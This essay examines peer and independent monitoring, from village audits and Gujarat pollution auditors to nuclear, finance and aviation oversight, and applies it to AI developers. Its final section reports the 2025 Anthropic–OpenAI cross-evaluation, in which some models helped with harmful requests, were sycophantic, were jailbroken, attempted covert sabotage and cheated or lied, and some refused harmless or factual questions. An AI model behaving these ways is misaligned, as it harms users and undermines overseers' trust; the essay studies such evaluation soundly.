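The researchers put the entrepreneurs into 274 groups of three to six and asked them to rank one another. They then gave $100 grants to a randomly chosen third of the entrepreneurs, which let them compare recipients with non-recipients at each level of the ranking. The average entrepreneur earned an extra 9.4% a month on the additional capital, while those whom their neighbours had ranked in the top third earned between 24% and 30%. Allocating the grants by the neighbours' reports would have more than tripled the resulting business growth, according to VoxDev's *Allocating capital to microentrepreneurs through community surveys in India*.

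The researchers told half of the respondents that their rankings would influence who received a grant. These respondents distorted their reports in favour of friends and family, so the researchers learned less of what they knew.

Hussam and colleagues tried letting other participants hear each report, and paying small sums for reports based on how they compared with those of other neighbours. Both helped remove the incentive to favour friends and relatives. Public reporting works because a neighbour who praises a lazy cousin in front of people who know the cousin looks foolish. The researchers could not pay for correct answers because nobody knew which answers were correct when the neighbours gave their reports.

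The online appendix of Hussam and colleagues describes the payment rule, called the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, which the computer scientists Jens Witkowski and David Parkes devised in 2012. It is easiest to follow for a yes-or-no question, such as "Is this woman among the most promising entrepreneurs here?" Each neighbour gives an answer and also forecasts what share of the others will answer yes. To score the first neighbour's answer, the researchers take a second neighbour's forecast and move it up if the first said yes, or down if she said no. They move it by the same distance either way, as far as the scale from 0 to 1 allows. They then check the adjusted forecast, *f*, against a third neighbour's answer:

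*score = 2f − f² if the third neighbour says yes, and 1 − f² if the third says no*

Suppose the second neighbour forecasts a 60% chance of yes. A yes from the first neighbour raises the forecast to 100%, and a no lowers it to 20%. The table shows her expected score, depending on how likely she thinks the third neighbour is to say yes.

| Her estimate that the third neighbour says yes | Expected score if she says yes | Expected score if she says no |
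|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 45% | 0.45 | 0.69 |

Someone who has seen the business do well has reason to think other neighbours have seen it too, so she expects more yeses than the forecast and scores better by saying yes. Someone who has seen it struggle expects fewer yeses and scores better by saying no. A person who knows only the forecast can expect 0.60 whatever she says, so the rule also rewards people for finding out how the business is doing. A second payment depends on each neighbour's own forecast, scored in the same way, which gives her a reason to forecast honestly.

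Under this rule, honesty is the best strategy only if the others are honest too, a weakness that matters for small groups of powerful companies. If all the neighbours agree to answer yes and to forecast that 100% will say yes, they all get the highest possible score. Neighbours in Amravati had little reason to organise this for a small payment, but three AI developers asked about each other's safety practices could easily arrange it.

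The payment must also exceed the gain from lying. In the table's example, a neighbour who should say no loses 0.24 points by saying yes. If a developer could win $50 million in business with a false accusation, each point would have to be worth more than about $208 million to keep it honest. Small payments could outweigh the gain from lying in Amravati because the prize was a $100 grant that would go to someone else.

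Masetto and Ubfal, in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, re-analysed the data and reproduced the main findings. They found one minor coding error that affected the estimates in one of the main tables. This supports the calculations, but it does not show that neighbours elsewhere know as much about one another as those in Amravati did. In early evidence from Ghana, Awadey, Boudreau and Davies (2026) report in *Embedding peer interactions in business support programmes* that networking among entrepreneurs produced information about peers that may help to direct grants and training. Peers may therefore learn about one another through organised contact as well as by living next door. Regular contact among AI developers would also make it easier for them to coordinate their answers.

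### Villagers and government auditors in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) compared official audits with monitoring by ordinary people in 608 villages in East and Central Java. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, at an average cost of about $8,900. An elected village team bought the materials and hired the workers, so its members could steal in several ways, such as billing for rocks that never arrived or charging the project for labour that villagers had donated.

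Olken measured theft by comparing each village's accounts with his own estimate of what its road had cost. His engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate the volume of materials, asked suppliers about prices and interviewed villagers about wages. He also had four short test roads built, with no theft, to find out how much sand and gravel is normally lost during construction. He calls the difference between the village's accounts and his estimate missing expenditure, and it averaged about 24% of the total.

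Officials in some randomly chosen villages learned before construction began that the government's audit agency would definitely inspect their project. In the other villages, the chance of an audit was about 4%. The auditors would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. The threat of an audit reduced missing expenditure on the roads from 27.7% to 19.2%, a fall of 8.5 percentage points. This estimate is borderline statistically significant (*p* = 0.058), and it shrinks to 4.8 points in one specification. The evidence is stronger when Olken includes the culverts and retaining walls built along with the roads, which gives a fall of about 9 points.

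Olken also tested two other treatments, meant to involve more villagers in the regular meetings where the team had to explain how it had spent the money. These meetings were nominally open, but Javanese villagers consider it rude to turn up uninvited, and the village head normally issued the invitations. Olken had 300 or 500 invitations distributed in each treated village, and in half of these villages he included an anonymous comment form. Attendance rose by about 40%, but missing expenditure fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

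Invitations reduced missing spending on labour by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing spending on materials, which made up about two-thirds of a road's cost, so the average effect was small. Workers at a meeting could demand their own wages, but the harm from missing materials was a slightly worse road, shared by the whole village. In related work, Olken found that villagers' suspicions of corruption were correlated with inflated prices for materials but almost unrelated to missing wages. Villagers therefore seem to have known more about the theft of materials but done less to stop it, which is the free-rider problem Stiglitz expected in large groups.

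The comment forms worked only when the village head's network did not control them. When schools distributed the forms, missing expenditure fell by 5 to 9 percentage points, although not every version of the estimate is statistically significant. When neighbourhood heads distributed them, missing expenditure did not fall and the comments were more positive, apparently because the heads had given the forms to people who liked the project. A survey of an AI developer's staff about safety would have the same problem if the company chose whom to ask.

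The audits left most of the theft in place, even though every treated village knew that an inspector was coming. The auditors reported some problem in 90% of villages, but it was usually procedural, such as irregular tendering (38%) or missing receipts (17%), and they almost never found proof that would support a prosecution. They were not simply corrupt, since the villages they marked higher for administration had less money missing by Olken's own measure, but they could not prove who had taken it.

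The penalty also affected how officials responded. Village heads who faced an election within two years responded most strongly, and missing expenditure in their villages fell to about 6%. Losing office was a more realistic threat than prison. Some officials also turned to a kind of favouritism that the auditors did not examine. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, where the average household's chance was 30%. Olken considers innocent explanations, such as relatives being more reliable workers, but the evidence suggests nepotism is more likely. Developers might similarly start cutting corners elsewhere if a monitor checks only their training compute figure.

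Each audit cost $335 and reduced theft by $468, and Olken estimates the net social benefit at about $250 per village. Auditing half of the villages might have achieved most of the effect for half the money, but he did not test that. He also warns that officials could learn to bribe auditors who kept coming back.

The experiment does not cleanly show that state monitoring works better than peer monitoring. The villagers were road users monitoring officials, rather than competitors monitoring each other. The two treatments also differed greatly in strength. The audits raised a village's chance of an inspection from 4% to 100%, while the invitations added about 15 people to meetings in a programme that already involved villagers more than most government projects do.

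### Who pays the auditor

Private auditors usually depend for their income on the companies they check, whereas the government auditors in Java did not depend on the villages. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat to test a different arrangement for private auditors. From 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the plant's emissions and reported them to the regulator.

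The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, despite seemingly strong safeguards. An auditor could not check the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report. Plants paid about $480 for an audit that would have cost roughly $800 to do properly, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

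The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, and about half of them went into the new scheme at random. It changed four things at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The study calls these visits backchecks.
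- From the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the backchecks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received about $700 per audit and the most accurate half about $1,050.

Towards the end of the second year, backchecks of plants under the old system found far more violations than auditors had reported. For fine dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the backchecks found 59%, so the auditors could have caught at most 12% of the violations. They reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for almost three-quarters of plants, but the backchecks found only 19% in that range. Auditors who made up readings apparently chose ones that were legal but not implausibly low.

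The table compares the two systems for all the pollutants in the study. The percentages follow from the regression results of Duflo and colleagues.

| Readings and system | Above the limit according to backchecks | Above the limit according to auditors |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants, plant pays | 44% | 16% |
| All pollutants, new scheme | 39% | 33% |
| Water, plant pays | 46% | 19% |
| Water, new scheme | 45% | 35% |
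| Air, plant pays | 41% | 10% |
| Air, new scheme | 27% | 30% |

Dividing the auditors' figure by the backchecks' figure gives an upper bound on the auditors' probability of detecting a violation. Across all pollutants, this bound was about 35% when the plant paid and 86% under the new scheme. The true probabilities are lower if some reported violations were false. The two sets of measurements were also taken on different days, so even honest measurements would not match perfectly.

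The bottom row of the table is the study's closest measure of false accusations. Under the new scheme, auditors reported air violations at a rate three percentage points higher than the backchecks found, a gap small enough to be chance. It still suggests that a scheme that makes auditors tougher should also count how often they report violations that don't exist. The bonus in Gujarat depended on matching the backchecks rather than on finding violations, so it avoided the danger of invented violations that Bova and colleagues saw in bounties.

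Duflo and colleagues tested whether the new scheme had attracted more honest auditors by looking at audit firms that worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm reported higher pollution at plants where the central pool paid it than at plants that paid it directly. The misreporting therefore came more from the arrangement than from the auditors' character.

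Six months after the last audits, plants in the new scheme polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than those in the comparison group. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Better detection changed behaviour mainly at the worst plants, where serious penalties were likely, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Regulators closed or disconnected plants, or threatened to, in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was up to 1.5 times the limit.

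The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes. The researchers had too few plants to test each one separately, and they argue that the changes depend on each other. Auditors could pocket a higher fee if there were no backchecks, and even with backchecks, plants could still shop for a lenient auditor unless auditors were randomly assigned. The accuracy bonus began only in the second year, which provides some evidence of its effect. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped at that point by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with the other plants. This is weaker evidence than the main result because something else could have changed at the same time. The study has no separate estimates for random assignment and central payment, which people often cite from it.

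The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges that did the backchecks might have started to collude with the auditors later on. About three in ten plants in each group filed no audit report, and the dirtiest plants may have been among them. The researchers estimate a cost of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but describe these numbers as far from definitive.

### How much inspectors know

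The Gujarat regulator also had its own inspectors, and the same researchers tested whether more visits from them would help. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which the regulator doubled the rate of inspection at a randomly chosen set of plants, so it could not send the extra inspections where it liked. The experiment ran alongside the one on auditors and partly in the same plants.

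Extra random inspections raised compliance only slightly, partly because the regulator already targeted the plants it expected to be the dirtiest. Those plants might get ten visits a year, while half of all plants got less than one. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. In an earlier version of the study, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) calculated that the average inspection cost plants about half as much in the group with extra random visits as in the other group, because it was less likely to reach an extreme polluter.

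The officials therefore had useful knowledge of where to look, so peers are not the only people with local knowledge. However, the study also found that the regulator's information on pollution was poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. The figure of three comes from simulation and depends on the model, whereas the small effect of the extra visits comes directly from the experiment.

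Random assignment worked well in the audit experiment because it determined which auditor went to each plant, which stopped plants from choosing a friendly one. In the inspection experiment, it determined which plants inspectors visited, so some visits were wasted on plants with few violations to find. A regulator could assign auditors at random and still use its judgement about where to send the most thorough checks. Some random visits remain useful, because a regulator that inspects only the plants it already suspects will never learn what it is missing at the others.

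### From villages and factories to AI developers

The best evidence for peers' local knowledge comes from Amravati, where neighbours could see each other's shops and customers every day. AI developers mostly see one another's products and can't see unreleased models. An industry agreement that opened some records to rivals would help developers learn more about each other, but it would also reveal more secrets that they could use commercially.

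A state authority would also start with less information than the inspectors in Gujarat, who had years of visits and readings from thousands of plants. A new AI regulator has only a few companies to oversee and hardly any inspection history. It can check every company, so choosing which ones to visit matters less. The difficult choice is which training runs, internal systems and test results to examine inside each company, and knowing that a developer is careless would help only a little with that.

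The finding about auditors' conflicts of interest transfers most directly to AI. AI evaluators who depend on a developer for contracts or access are in much the same position as the auditors whom plants hired in Gujarat, where audit firms reported differently once someone else chose and paid them. Brundage and colleagues call for standard terms of engagement that prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and for a body to oversee auditors. A proposal in California would assign auditors to AI developers. The Gujarat results support the general direction of these ideas, but the size of the effect came from a market where honest measurement had largely broken down, and evaluators who already do careful work have less room to improve.

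Random assignment is less effective when there are few auditors to choose from. Between 34 and 42 audit firms worked in the Gujarat regions. If only three organisations can audit a frontier AI developer, each can expect to meet every developer again soon and may want to sell them other services. Learning how a company trains its models also takes far longer than a one-day factory visit. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields such as financial auditing, where an auditor must first learn the client's books. However, longer assignments also give the auditor more time to become friendly with the client.

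Backchecks need more adjustment for AI. An audit team in Gujarat could check up to 15 plants. If each plant had an independent 20% chance of a backcheck in a given season, a team with 15 plants had only about a 3.5% chance of avoiding backchecks entirely (0.8¹⁵). An AI auditor with two clients would have a 64% chance (0.8²). To create a similar deterrent, an authority would have to repeat nearly every AI audit, at least in part, which would be feasible because there would be so few.

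Monitors must also be able to repeat the measurement. A factory that pollutes one week usually pollutes the next, so a second team can take another sample. An evaluator can rerun a safety test if the developer has kept the exact version of the model and gives access to it. But a second auditor can't observe a training run after it ends, and can only re-examine the logs that the first one saw. If the developer forged those logs, both auditors will reach the same wrong conclusion.

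Penalties mattered in the field experiments, as the deterrence models predict. Behaviour changed most where officials feared losing an election or plant managers feared that the plant would lose its electricity.

The evidence is thinnest on unjustified accusations, which is a serious gap for AI. Olken did not count how often government auditors accused an honest team, and Duflo and colleagues designed their study to catch auditors who were too lenient. The neighbours in Amravati lied to help their friends, not to hurt a competitor. The laboratory games were the only experiments in which people were seen harming others who had done nothing wrong, and they did so even with perfect information and only a few tokens at stake. The players were students, and nobody has run a comparable experiment with companies that could win a rival's customers by accusing it.

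## How monitoring worked in nuclear power, chemicals, finance and aviation

The field experiments lasted a few years at most and took place in villages, small shops and factories. Nuclear operators, chemical manufacturers, accounting firms and aircraft makers have had monitors for decades, with far more money and sometimes many lives at stake. Their effects are harder to measure because nobody assigned these monitors at random. But their long history can reveal things a short experiment can't, such as what happens to a monitor when its political support weakens.

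### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The industry then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), on the recommendation of a panel that President Carter had set up (Claims Journal, 2010, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*). Membership is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). The founders reasoned that one more accident could ruin all of them, so each operator stood to lose from another's carelessness.

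INPO tracks operating data continuously and sends teams to inspect plants. It has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026). This is peer monitoring run through a central office, and the people on loan bring recent experience of the work. Ho Nieh, chair of the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

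INPO grades the plants and tells the utilities' executives, but it does not publish the grades. Confidentiality makes it easier for plant staff to admit mistakes, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the grades are accurate or how many problems the inspectors missed. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had twice made exceptions and passed an assessment to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Insurers impose a milder penalty. They refer to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge, so a careless operator can lose money long before an accident.

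Camacho writes that the United States hasn't had a nuclear accident since. It is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained decades of experience. Every utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. In 1998, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects and estimated that it reduced unexpected shutdowns and increased time at full output. Those are measures of reliability, which is related to safety but not the same thing.

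Reliability does help explain why utilities cooperate. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, estimates that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. A utility that avoids a few shutdowns by following INPO's advice saves money, even if nobody would have punished it for ignoring that advice.

Nieh's praise warrants some caution because he has used the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer NRC inspections. If utilities listen to INPO partly because the NRC can shut down their plants, weakening the NRC could also weaken INPO.

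INPO has also had trouble recruiting start-ups. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully before the company knew how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. A former NRC official told Camacho that newcomers had not seen the gains in reliability and were more likely to regard INPO as red tape. A voluntary body can therefore lack the least experienced companies even when every established company has joined.

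### Chemicals

American chemical companies also shared a reputation. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the public blamed the industry as a whole. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care and made participation a condition of membership.

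The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress every year, and no outsider had to verify what they reported. The association could expel a company for persistently ignoring the codes, but it had not expelled any by the time King and Lenox studied the programme. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for this leniency, because it often restricts how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

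King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the toxic emissions that plants reported to the federal government from 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit in each year and each branch of the industry, and classed a plant as dirty for its type if it emitted more.

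Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members in 1990, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The second result is less certain, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time. That comparison relied on the few companies that joined late or left early, since most members had joined at the start and stayed. King and Lenox are more confident that membership did not speed up improvement than that it slowed improvement down.

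Other explanations are more favourable to the programme. Members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier. The programme may also have put pressure on companies outside it. Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, and non-members began to improve faster after 1990 while members continued at the same pace. If Responsible Care caused non-members to improve faster, comparing the two groups would understate its effect.

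*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of accidents by roughly two-thirds, after accounting for companies choosing whether to join. The results for emissions and accidents can both be right, because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, whereas people living nearby bear much of the harm from routine emissions.

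The industry later changed the scheme. One of its representatives told Duke University's student newspaper that the industry had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). King has since written that more successful schemes often use third parties to check compliance (*The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Tuck School of Business). His study with Lenox is therefore evidence about Responsible Care in its first years, when it had neither outside checks nor real sanctions.

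### From boiler owners to TÜV

In January 1865 a steam boiler exploded in a brewery in Mannheim, killing the attendant and seriously injuring four men. Prussian officials had inspected boilers regularly since 1856, but the more liberal state of Baden, where Mannheim lay, had no inspections. A year later, 22 Baden businessmen founded a company to inspect and insure boilers, as Meile der Innovationen recounts in *Technical Supervisory Association 1866*. They followed the example of steam users in Manchester, according to TÜV Nord's *A brief history of the steam engine*.

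Few others joined until 1868, when the Baden trade ministry called on every boiler operator to do so. The company could then employ its first engineer, Carl Isambert. He found badly designed boilers, wedged safety valves and owners who did not know how to run their machines safely, so he taught as well as inspected. After a year he reported, in an assessment of his own work, that none of the boilers he had inspected was in acute danger of exploding. The most useful comparison would be with Prussia, where the state inspected boilers, but Meile der Innovationen, a local history site, gives no accident figures for either.

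The idea spread quickly, and Germany had twenty such associations within ten years. They did not agree on binding principles for testing materials until 1881, so for 15 years their engineers decided for themselves what counted as safe. Around 1900 the German states began transferring their own inspection duties to the associations. This saved the states money, and the companies were glad to keep officials out of their factories.

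In this way, a club of owners who had their own boilers checked became third-party inspectors with official duties. Their successors, the TÜV companies, now inspect cars, lifts and much else around the world, and compete with one another for the work. *Germany's TÜV inspection system explained* (DW) reports that a dam in Brazil collapsed and killed hundreds of people not long after one of these companies, TÜV Süd, had inspected it. The collapse alone does not show whether the inspectors were careless, dependent on the client or just wrong.

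*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies follow the TÜV example before a disaster forces them to. Each company might pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would come to about $10 million to $50 million. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so that no assessor depended on a single developer. Mannheim would be a discouraging precedent for a voluntary fund, because most boiler owners did not join until the government pressed them to.

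### Finance

Listed companies pay the accounting firms that audit them. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also earned millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than risk upsetting a valuable client. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen collapsed the following year. We can't tell from one scandal how much the fees mattered, but the experiment in Gujarat found the same bias when plants paid their auditors.

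Before the Enron scandal, accounting firms checked one another through peer reviews. After Enron and other accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. Companies still pay for their audits, but the board's inspectors re-examine some of those audits. They inspect firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least once every three years, and the board must publish a report on each inspection.

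Public inspectors seem to have been better than peers at telling good auditors from bad ones. Zhang and Gunny's *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* found that, among the smaller audit firms, clients of auditors with seriously deficient inspection reports were more likely to have to correct their published accounts later. These clients also had higher abnormal accruals, which are paper profits or losses that ordinary business does not explain and can be a sign of manipulation. Another version of the paper applied similar measures to the old peer reviews and found no evidence that those reviews distinguished audit quality.

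It is less certain that inspections improved audits. *The effect of PCAOB inspections on Big 4 audit quality* (Carcello, Hollingsworth and Mastrolia, 2011) found that abnormal accruals fell among clients of the four largest audit firms after the first inspection and again after the second. The paper calls this preliminary evidence. Other parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act took effect in the same years and could have caused some of the fall.

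Auditors also complain of undue accusations. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* describes interviews in which auditors said that inspectors' findings typically reflected differences of professional judgement. The law gives an accounting firm 30 days to challenge a draft report before the board publishes it. This protects firms from mistaken findings but also lets them lobby against correct ones.

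That opportunity matters more when the board is under political pressure. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, has recently replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. In August 2026 the board published unusually good inspection results for the four largest audit firms (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?*, 2026). In 2022 and 2023, inspectors found that 26% of the audits they examined lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. The figure fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young it fell from 37% in 2023 to 5% in 2025.

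The article puts the odds that chance explains the latest fall at 1 in 14,000, a figure that an AI model calculated and the writer checked. The cause could be better audits or softer inspections, but the article calls any answer speculative because the process is confidential. The published rate doesn't show which, because it would be 8% if 8% of audits were deficient and inspectors reported them all, or if 20% were deficient and inspectors reported two in five. The earlier trend would have brought the rate down to between 14% and 17%, so some of the improvement may well be real. To find out how much, somebody would have to re-inspect a sample of the same audits.

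### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new type of American airliner, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work. About 1,500 Boeing employees acted as the FAA's representatives. They knew the aircraft far better than a visiting official could, but Boeing paid and supervised them.

Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure majority staff, 2020) examines how the aircraft won approval. In 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before final approval, it had delegated 79 of 91.

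The FAA meant to delegate routine matters and keep new or critical ones. It kept the safety documents on MCAS at first, but later delegated those too. Its office for overseeing Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, about one for every 60 representatives. An international review that the FAA commissioned found that the agency's specialists did not know enough about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it.

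People inside Boeing knew of problems. A company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and considered the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test, and no rule required it to. In several cases the FAA's representatives at Boeing raised concerns with the company but not with the FAA, again because they had no duty to. The international review also found that Boeing's internal procedures made it hard for these representatives to contact the FAA directly.

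Pressure on the representatives made matters worse. In a survey Boeing conducted in November 2016, 39% of them said they had experienced undue pressure. The Senate Commerce Committee later described an employee who had to test engines on the FAA's behalf while also preparing them to pass. House investigators found that, within the FAA itself, senior managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts on two safety questions, the rudder cables of the 737 MAX and the lightning protection of the earlier 787.

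The case against delegation in general is weaker. The FAA had used it for more than 50 years, and American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. The crashes are better evidence against delegating approval of a new and dangerous system to employees who had no duty to report their concerns, when the regulator had too few experts to find the problems itself. Democratic staff wrote the House report, though the international review reached similar conclusions about oversight.

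### Conditions that recur

The schemes differed in who employed the inspectors and in what could happen to a company that ignored them.

| Scheme | Who checks | Who pays the checker | What backs it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Industry body with staff on loan from members | The utilities together | Insurers and the NRC |
| Early Responsible Care | Each company checks itself | The company | Expulsion, which never happened |
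| Early boiler inspection | Engineers working for the association | The boiler owners together | A ministry's call to join, later official duties |
| Audits since 2002 | Accounting firms | The company they audit | Inspections by the PCAOB |
| Boeing's FAA representatives | Boeing employees | Boeing | An understaffed FAA |

A shared loss seems to prompt competitors to set up a scheme. Utilities, boiler owners and chemical companies all acted after an accident that damaged more than the company responsible. But a shared loss doesn't ensure that the scheme works. King and Lenox suggest that the chemical companies were protecting their reputation rather than the environment, and a trade association can do that by changing public opinion without reducing emissions. A careless company may even join to avoid scrutiny.

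Outside enforcement helps with that problem. King and Lenox propose that sanctions come from "informed outsiders", who have no competitive interest in the outcome but know enough to judge it. The NRC could fill this role for INPO, and the Baden ministry at least got boiler owners to join. The FAA had the legal authority but lacked the information, and the PCAOB may be losing some of its independence. So a public body backing a scheme is useful only if it has its own experts and its political overseers let them report what they find.

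These patterns are suggestive at best. Enron and the 737 MAX are famous because they failed, and writers on self-regulation return to INPO because it appears to have succeeded. Industries where monitoring worked or failed without attracting attention are missing. INPO also differed from Responsible Care in its inspectors, insurers, regulator and number of companies, so comparing the two can't show which difference mattered.

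### The nuclear model and AI

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues that industry groups were key to improving safety in nuclear power and aviation, and that similar groups in AI could draw on the developers' own expertise and resources. The Frontier Model Forum, which several large AI developers belong to, is one candidate for this role. Few outsiders understand frontier training runs, so staff on loan from other developers could notice things an ordinary inspector would miss.

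The best argument against copying INPO is that AI lacks some of the features that set INPO apart. According to King and Lenox's summary of Joseph Rees's close study, INPO had few members, government regulation reduced the competition between them, and the NRC served as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". AI also has few developers, but they compete more strongly. An AI developer that opened its training logs to a rival might help that rival take its customers, a risk that utilities did not face when they lent engineers to INPO. No American agency licenses frontier models as the NRC licenses reactors. The benefits to members may also differ, since preventing an emergency shutdown saves a utility money immediately, while a safety test that delays a model's release can cost its developer sales.

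The objection is strongest against an industry body that replaces regulation. When a presidential commission considered a body like INPO for offshore oil drilling after the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, its co-chairman said any such body would supplement strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reported. An AI version could start with work that reveals few trade secrets, such as sharing incident reports and test methods, while a state authority kept the power to inspect and punish. Without a state authority, a body set up by developers would have INPO's expertise but only weak sanctions, as Responsible Care did in its early years.

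## AI developers as monitors of one another

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) described the exercise as the first of its kind. It is still the best evidence of what rival AI developers do when they agree to check each other.

### The 2025 exercise

Both companies used the public API, which lets any paying customer's software send requests to a model. Each relaxed some of the external safety filters that would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already on sale. With the filters relaxed, the testers had slightly more access than a customer but far less than an employee.

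*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's side of the exercise. One version of Claude invented the situations and played the users, and another scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was scoring. The scores were averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with clearly harmful requests, such as planning attacks or making drugs, more readily than Anthropic expected, and a simple direct request was usually enough. Overall, o3 did as well as Anthropic's models or better, although it refused harmless requests more often. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user.

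OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. On factual questions without web search, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, so they made fewer false statements but were less useful. OpenAI also tested the models in 13 scenarios designed to elicit cheating or lying, running each one 100 times. Sonnet 4 and o3 did so least often.

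Neither company seems to have used its report to attack the other. Anthropic gave o3 a favourable review, and both companies published unflattering results about themselves. They exchanged results before publication, which helped them correct misunderstandings. But the exchange, and knowing that the other was about to publish too, may also have made them more polite.

### Skilled testers, unfamiliar models

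The reports describe measurement errors, several of which made the rival's models look worse than they were. Anthropic's software handled tools, such as file access, in a way that suited Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of conversations, and Bowman and colleagues write that the software was almost certainly the cause. In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models did worse than o3 in one jailbreak scenario until the researchers accounted for the automatic grader's mistakes.

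Testing errors could also make a rival's models look safer than they were. In Anthropic's test of covert sabotage, Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, but mostly because they worked better with Anthropic's software, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns. OpenAI had developed almost all its scenarios for testing cheating by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller models, so the scenarios may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude.

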